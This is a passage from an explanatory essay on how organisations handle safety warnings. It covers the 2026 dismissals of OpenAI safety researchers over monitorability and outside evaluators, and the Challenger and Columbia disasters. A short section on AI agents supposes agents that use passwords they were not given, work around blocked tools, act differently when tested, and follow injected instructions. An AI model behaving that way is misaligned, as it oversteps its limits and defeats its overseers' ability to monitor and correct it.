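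- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money already earned
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

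OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline partly met the second request, but it belongs to the company rather than an independent organisation, so callers still have to trust the company with what happens next.

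In July, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from approaching regulators. That summer, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman about the company's safety practices, citing the insiders' warnings and his own statement that testing before release was vital. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had faced a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. It later published its policy on raising concerns, and California has since given some AI employees legal protection.

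The earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, had raised the question of what happens to people who go over their managers' heads. He wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board, using it as a bypass channel, a route to decision-makers that avoids the observer's own managers. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says that the human resources department formally warned him after he went to the board, and that OpenAI later gave the same concerns as a reason for dismissing him. OpenAI also alleged that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, which he denies. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner was told that he would have kept his job if not for the memo. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure.

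In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed its plan to allow sexually explicit conversations in ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". In both cases the company gave misconduct as a ground for dismissing an employee who had raised an objection. Two disputed cases are not enough to show a policy of retaliation, particularly when nobody outside OpenAI knows how many employees raised similar objections and kept their jobs.

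### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in the *Hindustan Times*.

All three had worked on keeping AI models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought for this purpose. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies began to discuss designs for models that would reason for longer but write less of their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such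 designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

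Korbak had meanwhile become OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak says he raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

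On 1 September, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak, and its security team questioned the three researchers and others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*, and the three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

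They say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. The table combines what they told the newspaper with their public posts, as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
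|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much with outside safety groups and used disappearing messages | He never shared the company's intellectual property | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Korbak | He dealt with METR through unsanctioned channels and used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are good security practice | The same comment on Signal |
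| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting work, asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to preserve monitorability and to protect open discussion between its own researchers and others in the field. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Before the dismissals, they wrote, they could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety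 before the company's near-term corporate interests. Korbak believes the reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI rejects this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's 9 October statement, in which its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter that keeping models monitorable required an industry-wide commitment. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling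 went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

### How much the dismissals prove

Each account leaves something unexplained. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was. It said Wang's access was not a problem, so it is unclear what she did wrong. Employers have ordinary reasons to keep such details private, including the privacy of the people they dismiss. The researchers' account does not explain why OpenAI tolerated months of open criticism before it acted. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a July letter calling for slower development, so holding such views cannot by itself have led to dismissal.

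Both accounts could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because of who they were. Knowing how OpenAI treated other people who used Signal for similar work would help settle this. The researchers' account would become much more plausible if colleagues who had never criticised the company used Signal the same way and received only a warning. OpenAI's account would become much more plausible if it had also dismissed people outside the safety teams for the same conduct.

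It is also possible that nobody meant to target safety staff. A leak investigation naturally begins with employees who talk to outsiders, and those who work with independent evaluators do so every week. A uniform confidentiality rule will therefore most affect the people whose work involves sharing findings outside the company.

Colleagues have to judge their own risk without knowing which explanation is correct. Suppose that before October an OpenAI employee thought there was a 10% chance the company punished people for raising concerns, and that three such dismissals were four times as likely if it did as if it didn't. After the dismissals, the employee's estimate should rise to about 31%. The employee could think OpenAI's account is more likely and still decide to keep a weak finding private.

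The direct evidence of fear is limited. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute and was repeating what others had told him. thezvi notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the affair. Fear could explain their silence, but so could company rules or a belief that the dismissals were fair.

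The fear may also be narrower than the researchers suggest. The reasons they report hearing for the dismissals mostly concern contact with outsiders. Colleagues who take those reasons at face value may stop talking to evaluators but keep arguing with managers. Findings would still enter the reporting chain, but fewer people outside it could check what reached leaders. Clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which Korbak has asked for, would reduce this caution whichever side is right about the dismissals.

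Neither side had changed its position by late October. *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview since losing their jobs to NPR on 23 October, and said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

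On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. This addressed the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the terms restrict what employees can tell the assessors. Assessors at Apollo Research, one of the four groups, must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak with additional employees. That helps assessors who already know whom to ask, but it doesn't help a worried employee who wants to approach them without the company's knowledge.

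Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader on paper. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic promises METR "employee-like access" and tells staff to share information, except in categories such as model design.

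### What a survey of lab staff would have to measure

Disputed dismissals provide little evidence of how testers ordinarily decide whether to mention an odd transcript. Reliable survey data on that decision are scarce. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has campaigned for these companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Employees can use a published policy to find out which channels exist, but it does not show whether they would use them.

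The July letter on slowing AI development gives a rough idea of how many staff will take a public position. Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies. But people sign a letter because they agree with it, and someone willing to endorse a general call for caution may not be willing to tell their own manager that a particular model should not ship.

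A staff survey could understate or overstate how many people withhold safety concerns. Suppose that 30% of employees have withheld one. If only a fifth of them answer the survey, but half of the other employees do, the result will be about 15%. A survey that a whistleblower organisation distributes through its own contacts could overstate the figure by reaching mostly people who already distrust their employer.

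An established way to ask employees whether they have withheld a concern is to make each answer deniable. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person withheld a concern, but the company can still estimate how many people did. If 65% say "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% have withheld a concern. Asking separately about fear, futility, loyalty and doubt would show the company which it needs to address.

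## Challenger: how a known fault became an accepted risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through the seals of a booster rocket. Engineers had been finding heat damage on such seals for more than four years and had warned about it in memos, one of which began with the word "HELP!" Some argued against the launch until late the night before, but the officials who gave final approval did not know that anyone had objected because of the seals.

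### The joint and its seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster motors consisted of steel segments. Where two segments met, a pair of rubber O-rings had to keep the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced it to the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand motor.

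The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the metal parts of the joint together. In a 1977 test the parts bent away from each other instead, so the rubber rings had to fill a widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, compared a cold ring to a brick being shoved into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge.

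Thiokol measured the effect of temperature in 1985, and the Presidential Commission gives the results in its history of the fault. At 100°F (38°C) a ring stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

### How damage became acceptable

The first warnings came from Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. After the 1977 test, a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved that the joint would cause serious trouble. Ray then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently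 never received copies.

In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary O-ring, the one nearer the gas. The designers had expected no erosion. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in that type of joint on a recovered booster, but managers left it out of the headquarters review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

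NASA at first classed the joint as Criticality 1R, which meant its failure could kill the crew but a backup existed. Marshall removed the "R" in December 1982, after tests convinced its managers that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters approved in March 1983. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

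Erosion returned in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted erosion because of this margin of about 5%. Managers had reframed erosion, a sign that the design was not working, as wear with a permitted limit.

On a flight in April 1985, erosion exceeded the limit. In the joint between the motor and its nozzle, gas eroded 0.171 inches of a primary ring, which never sealed, and also eroded the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint (a formal hold on later flights) and then waived it six times in a row. He imposed no hold for the joints between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it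 was suspect for the other.

Thiokol had set up a task force to fix the seals, but in December 1985, with no repair ready, the company asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system. When Rogers asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old entries closed. Staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the constraint was missing from the final reviews.

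### From eighteen pages to one chart

Before each flight, a readiness review moved up through four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their equipment at Level IV, and project managers such as Mulloy reviewed it at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at Johnson Space Center, was at Level II. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the Level I review for Challenger's flight.

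The reviews after a January 1985 launch show how a finding changed along this route. The rings on that flight were at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. Hot gas had passed two primary rings in the joints between segments, leaving soot that Boisjoly described as jet black. The table is based on the Presidential Commission's account.

| Date in 1985 | Audience | What Thiokol or Marshall told them |
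|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Marshall's motor project office | Gas got past a primary ring, and cold made this more likely. The next flight could show the same behaviour. The condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". |
| 12 February | Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office | An 18-page analysis. Cold made leakage more likely, and the next flight could show the same behaviour. The condition is acceptable. |
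| 21 February | Level I, headquarters | One chart. The risk is acceptable because exposure is brief and there is a second ring. Temperature does not appear. |

The last version is the softest, and it relies on a backup that Marshall had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. Anyone at headquarters who read only the chart had no reason to ask about the weather.

Headquarters received a much fuller account that August, when Thiokol and Marshall presented every known case of erosion. They recommended faster work on a repair but said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the history was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, so the filtering of information on its way to headquarters cannot explain everything that went wrong. But the briefing bypassed Aldrich, whose Level II office was supposed to be told of such problems.

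By then, engineers at Thiokol were writing to their own managers. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that people could die if a joint failed, and Robert Ebeling complained in his October "HELP!" memo that other departments were delaying the task force. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this view, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

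### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected a launch temperature below freezing. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon, and at 8:45 p.m. Florida time they joined a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

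The engineers argued that cold rings would seal more slowly, perhaps too slowly for the second ring to help. Their evidence was the bench tests and the soot from the January 1985 flight. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more had leaked on the colder flight. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber responded to cold.

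George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy thought the data did not change the case for flying. He objected to setting a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and acknowledged that he may have asked whether NASA would have to wait until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, using photographs and a sketch, but stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other executives decided to recommend the launch. They relied on tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, and on the second ring as a backup. Lund later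 said that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not.

When the call resumed, Joseph Kilminster, one of the four executives, read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked if anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

Reinartz's deputy had advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss whether rough seas would stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but neither mentioned the rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. Lucas did not pass this on either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he said that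 the "reporting chain" did not require him to.

Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F, though people tend to say such things after a disaster, and NASA might have found reasons to launch anyway. But none of the four had the chance to overrule the engineers, because the dispute never reached them. Lucas was told of it, but as a settled matter.

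### What the temperature data could show

In that night's discussions, the managers compared temperatures only among flights with heat-damaged rings. Cherry reprints the resulting chart in *Challenger*. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged rings in the joints between segments, five flights from 57°F to 70°F had one each, and a flight at 75°F had two. The points form a rough U, and people on the call concluded from it that temperature made no difference. Cherry asks whether they would have read the chart correctly if the warmest of these flights had had one damaged ring instead of two.

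The managers left out the flights without damage because these seemed uninformative, but every undamaged flight took place at 66°F (19°C) or above. The Presidential Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below and on three of the twenty warmer ones. Inspectors had seen the O-rings from only nineteen of those twenty, because one flight's boosters were lost at sea.

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 1 in 253. But a careful manager might have suspected the leak tests instead. Before launch, technicians tested the joints with pressurised air, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas through. Damage became more common after NASA raised the test pressure, and all four cold flights took place after that. The Commission's flight records can be used to separate the effect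 of temperature from that of test pressure.

| Flights compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 with inspected rings | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| The 15 with the highest test pressure | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

The pattern also holds among flights tested at the same pressure, where the corresponding chance is 1 in 91. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after the results were known.

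A joint can hold even when a ring is damaged, so the damage counts do not give the probability of an accident. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 inspected flights to estimate that probability in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They put the probability of a catastrophic failure in these joints at 13% or more at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at Challenger's launch. Waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2%.

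The three statisticians knew which part had failed and which variable to examine, while the people on the call had one evening and many other parts to worry about. The statisticians' estimate also extends a trend to a temperature 22°F below that of any earlier flight. But the simple count of damaged and undamaged flights needed no statistical model, and someone could have made it that night.

People disagree about who should have made it. The engineers had sent handwritten slides of figures from past launches, and Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, argued that a proper presentation would have been much more persuasive, according to LibreTexts' *Data Visualization*. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, reject his charge that the engineers were at fault. The engineers had drawn the right conclusion from their evidence, and their managers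 had accepted it until NASA objected.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman thought about 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets in general, and that engineers might get it below 1 in 100 with special care.

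The shuttle's flight record was too short to settle the disagreement or to produce the managers' figure. If the risk of failure were 1 in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79% of the time, and even at 1 in 25 they would succeed 38% of the time. NASA had long resisted calculating such probabilities, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former head of reliability as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

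Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the shuttle, or may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean that they and their engineers had hardly communicated. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find violations.

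In Vaughan's account, the people who worked on the boosters found unexpected damage, formally recognised it as a risk, analysed it, decided that a safety margin remained, and accepted it. The shuttle then flew safely. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with a design that allowed none. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept anomalies because earlier ones have done no harm. The signs were also mixed, since flights without damage came between flights with it.

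She then asked why nobody at NASA or Thiokol stopped the process. Part of her answer was what she called the culture of production. Budgets were tight, schedules were full, and every shuttle flew with known imperfections that someone had formally accepted. Engineers also expected one another to support their arguments with numbers. By that standard, Boisjoly's photographs of soot were weak evidence, and managers who rejected them could believe they were being rigorous.

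People outside the booster group might have seen the pattern, but Vaughan argued that structural secrecy prevented them. She meant that the division of labour, the rules and the summaries concealed the problem without anyone intending it. Mulloy's testimony to the Presidential Commission fits her account. He said the teleconference concerned a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. Aldrich later found that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to his office.

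The Commission blamed individual managers more than Vaughan did. It criticised Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's charge was, in summary, that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan accepted at most that they should have known.

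The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry in 1986, thought the Commission made too much of poor communication. It saw the basic failure as years of bad technical decisions by senior people who knew enough to act. Others saw deliberate pressure. According to the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly described Mason as pressing for the launch, and the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what she should have explained by power.

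The record does not fully support the claim that managers followed the rules. NASA required launch constraints to go to Level II, and Mulloy's never did. But outright concealment is also hard to believe, because in January 1985 Mulloy urgently ordered a summary of every case of erosion. Normalization seems to better explain the four years in which damage became routine. It explains the evening before the launch less well, because the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal, and their managers changed the recommendation after a customer complained about it.

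### Why a lucky escape looks like success

Feynman compared NASA's repeated launch decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next turn seem safer. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this kind of reasoning in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including students, NASA employees and contractors, rated a manager whose unmanned spacecraft mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed, although the manager made the same decisions in each case.

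In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses had made the danger feel smaller. They also considered whether participants were sensibly lowering their estimates of the risk, since surviving a risk is some evidence that it is low.

How much a near miss should change an estimate of risk depends on what was observed besides the outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a joint is unsound. An unsound joint fails on 2% of flights and shows damage without failing on another 48%, while a sound joint never fails and shows damage on 5%. After a flight that returns with damage, someone who records only that it "returned safely" would lower the estimate from 10% to 9.8%, while someone who takes the damage into account would raise it to 52%. A report that gives only the outcome therefore leaves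 out most of the evidence about the joint.

### Harmless rule-breaking by AI agents

People are most likely to normalize a warning sign when they see it often but the harm it points to is rare. Normalization is also more likely when those who explain the sign have a schedule to meet, and when they report to their superiors only what differs from earlier cases. The Commission criticised NASA for reporting this way, because it let serious problems drop out of the reporting system once they became familiar.

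Companies that test AI agents can easily meet all these conditions. An agent may use a password it was not given, or work around a blocked tool, hundreds of times without doing damage. Engineers attribute the behaviour to something like a badly designed task and label it a known issue. Suppose the company investigates only when the incident rate rises by more than 25% in a month. If the rate starts at 1 run in 1,000 and rises by exactly 25% every month, it will reach nearly 15 in 1,000 after a year without triggering an investigation.

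The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He wrote about companies that let agents act on the output of language models with few checks, even though the models are unreliable and an attacker can steer them with instructions hidden in a web page or document. He argued that these companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of security. A misaligned agent could also cause harm with no attacker involved.

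In some respects the agents are a harder problem than the rings. Training can reinforce an agent's rule-breaking, while flights had no comparable effect on the rings. Thiokol could cut pieces out of a ring to find out how much damage it would survive, but a company can't run a comparable test to find out how much rule-breaking it can tolerate before an agent does serious harm. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

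AI companies can repeat a test thousands of times in isolation, changing one condition at a time to see whether the rule-breaking stops. NASA had 24 flights to learn from and risked a crew on each. But the danger is less clear-cut for AI companies than it was for NASA, which had stated in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. Much of what agents do wrong does come from faulty tasks, and a company that halted work over every instance would get little done.

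Challenger is a poor guide to how often tolerating a known fault ends in disaster, since people study the case because it ended in one. NASA accepted many other known faults that never destroyed a shuttle. An estimate of the danger would have to include those cases, just as the temperature chart should have included the flights that came back undamaged.

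## Columbia: how engineers came to have to prove the danger

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned from a 16-day flight, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing, which let hot gas in during re-entry. NASA had film of the strike by the second day of the flight. Its engineers and managers asked three times for military pictures of the wing in orbit, but no one took any. The fullest account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

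### What the film showed

The foam kept ice from forming on the tank, and NASA's design rules did not allow the foam to come off. But debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and managers came to treat the damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. This was another case of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a block shaped by hand near where the tank joined the shuttle.

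In October 2002, a piece of foam from this ramp dented part of a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it before the next launch. Managers instead asked the tank project to look for the cause, and let the deadline slip past the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam again. The Board later found seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%.

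On 17 January, the day after Columbia's launch, the photo analysts saw on film that a large object had hit the left wing. One tracking camera had lost the shuttle, a second was out of focus and a third showed only the top of the wing, so nobody could see the damage. The analysts had never seen so large a piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. They emailed the clip to engineers and managers across the programme. That afternoon, before any analysis had begun, someone wrote in a log that the contractors would not work on the problem over the holiday weekend because managers were not very concerned about it.

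Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated that the foam had struck at about 750 feet per second (820 km/h) and measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They joined a group of NASA and contractor specialists called the Debris Assessment Team. Rodney Rocha of NASA co-led it with Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, the company that ran most shuttle operations. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" in such cases, but the group never formally received that status, so no senior manager was responsible for directing its work.

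A Boeing engineer estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that predicts how deep debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. He had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to so large an object. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small objects and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. For the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, the engineers extrapolated from tests with ice and judged that the lighter foam would not break through.

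### Three requests for pictures

The team wanted pictures because it could not tell exactly where the foam had hit, and some parts of the wing were much more vulnerable than others. Such requests were officially supposed to go through the flight dynamics officer in Mission Control, but according to the Board's account, all three started elsewhere.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
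|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale telephoned a military liaison on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager whose staff were on the team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin asked a military office what a request would involve |
| 21 January | Rocha, on behalf of the team | Paul Shack, a manager in NASA's engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle programme was not asking for pictures |

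Rocha's email asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent it through his own department because the managers running the flight had taken so little part in the team's work. Those managers then saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during the flight. When Austin told her on 22 January about the approaches to the military, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them knew of one. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and has said publicly that she did not know its members wanted pictures. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of Hale's call. According to notes from that day, Ham said that NASA could do nothing about any damage the pictures revealed.

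The cancellation was mainly a response to the calls Hale and Austin had made, but the engineers took it as the answer to their own request. Rocha wrote an email calling the cancellation wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", then showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a Mission Control representative offered to try to get the pictures for him. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data. The team also considered adding a slide about the need for pictures to its presentation, but decided against it.

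### What the Mission Management Team heard

NASA's rules called for the Mission Management Team to meet every day, but it met only five times during the flight. On 21 January Ham told the team that the foam was "not really a factor during the flight". She was more interested in whether NASA had been right to keep flying after earlier foam losses. If that decision had been wrong, NASA might have to delay the next launch, and managers were already struggling to meet a February 2004 deadline for a section of the space station.

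At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the Debris Assessment Team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team said that it did not know where the foam had hit and that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything Crater had been tested on. It also said that its analysis, though limited, did not show a danger to the flight.

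McCormack summarised this for the Mission Management Team an hour later, without the slides. He said there could be significant tile damage but no sign that heat would burn through, and added that "obviously there is a lot of uncertainty in all this". Ham asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack said "Right." Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

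Some of the warning did reach managers. On 22 January Ham asked whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle. Austin replied that afternoon with a capitalised "NO", explaining that foam damage could destroy part of the structure and naming the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. But Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, expected only a gouge like those on earlier flights. He was not an expert on the carbon panels. Ham therefore knew that foam could in principle destroy a shuttle, but may not have known that the engineers studying this strike thought they needed pictures to assess it properly.

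Selective reporting also happened at lower levels. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of engineers, including Rocha, but shared the worst scenario only with his own managers and a few others. None of these concerns reached the Mission Management Team.

### A finding too weak to earn its own test

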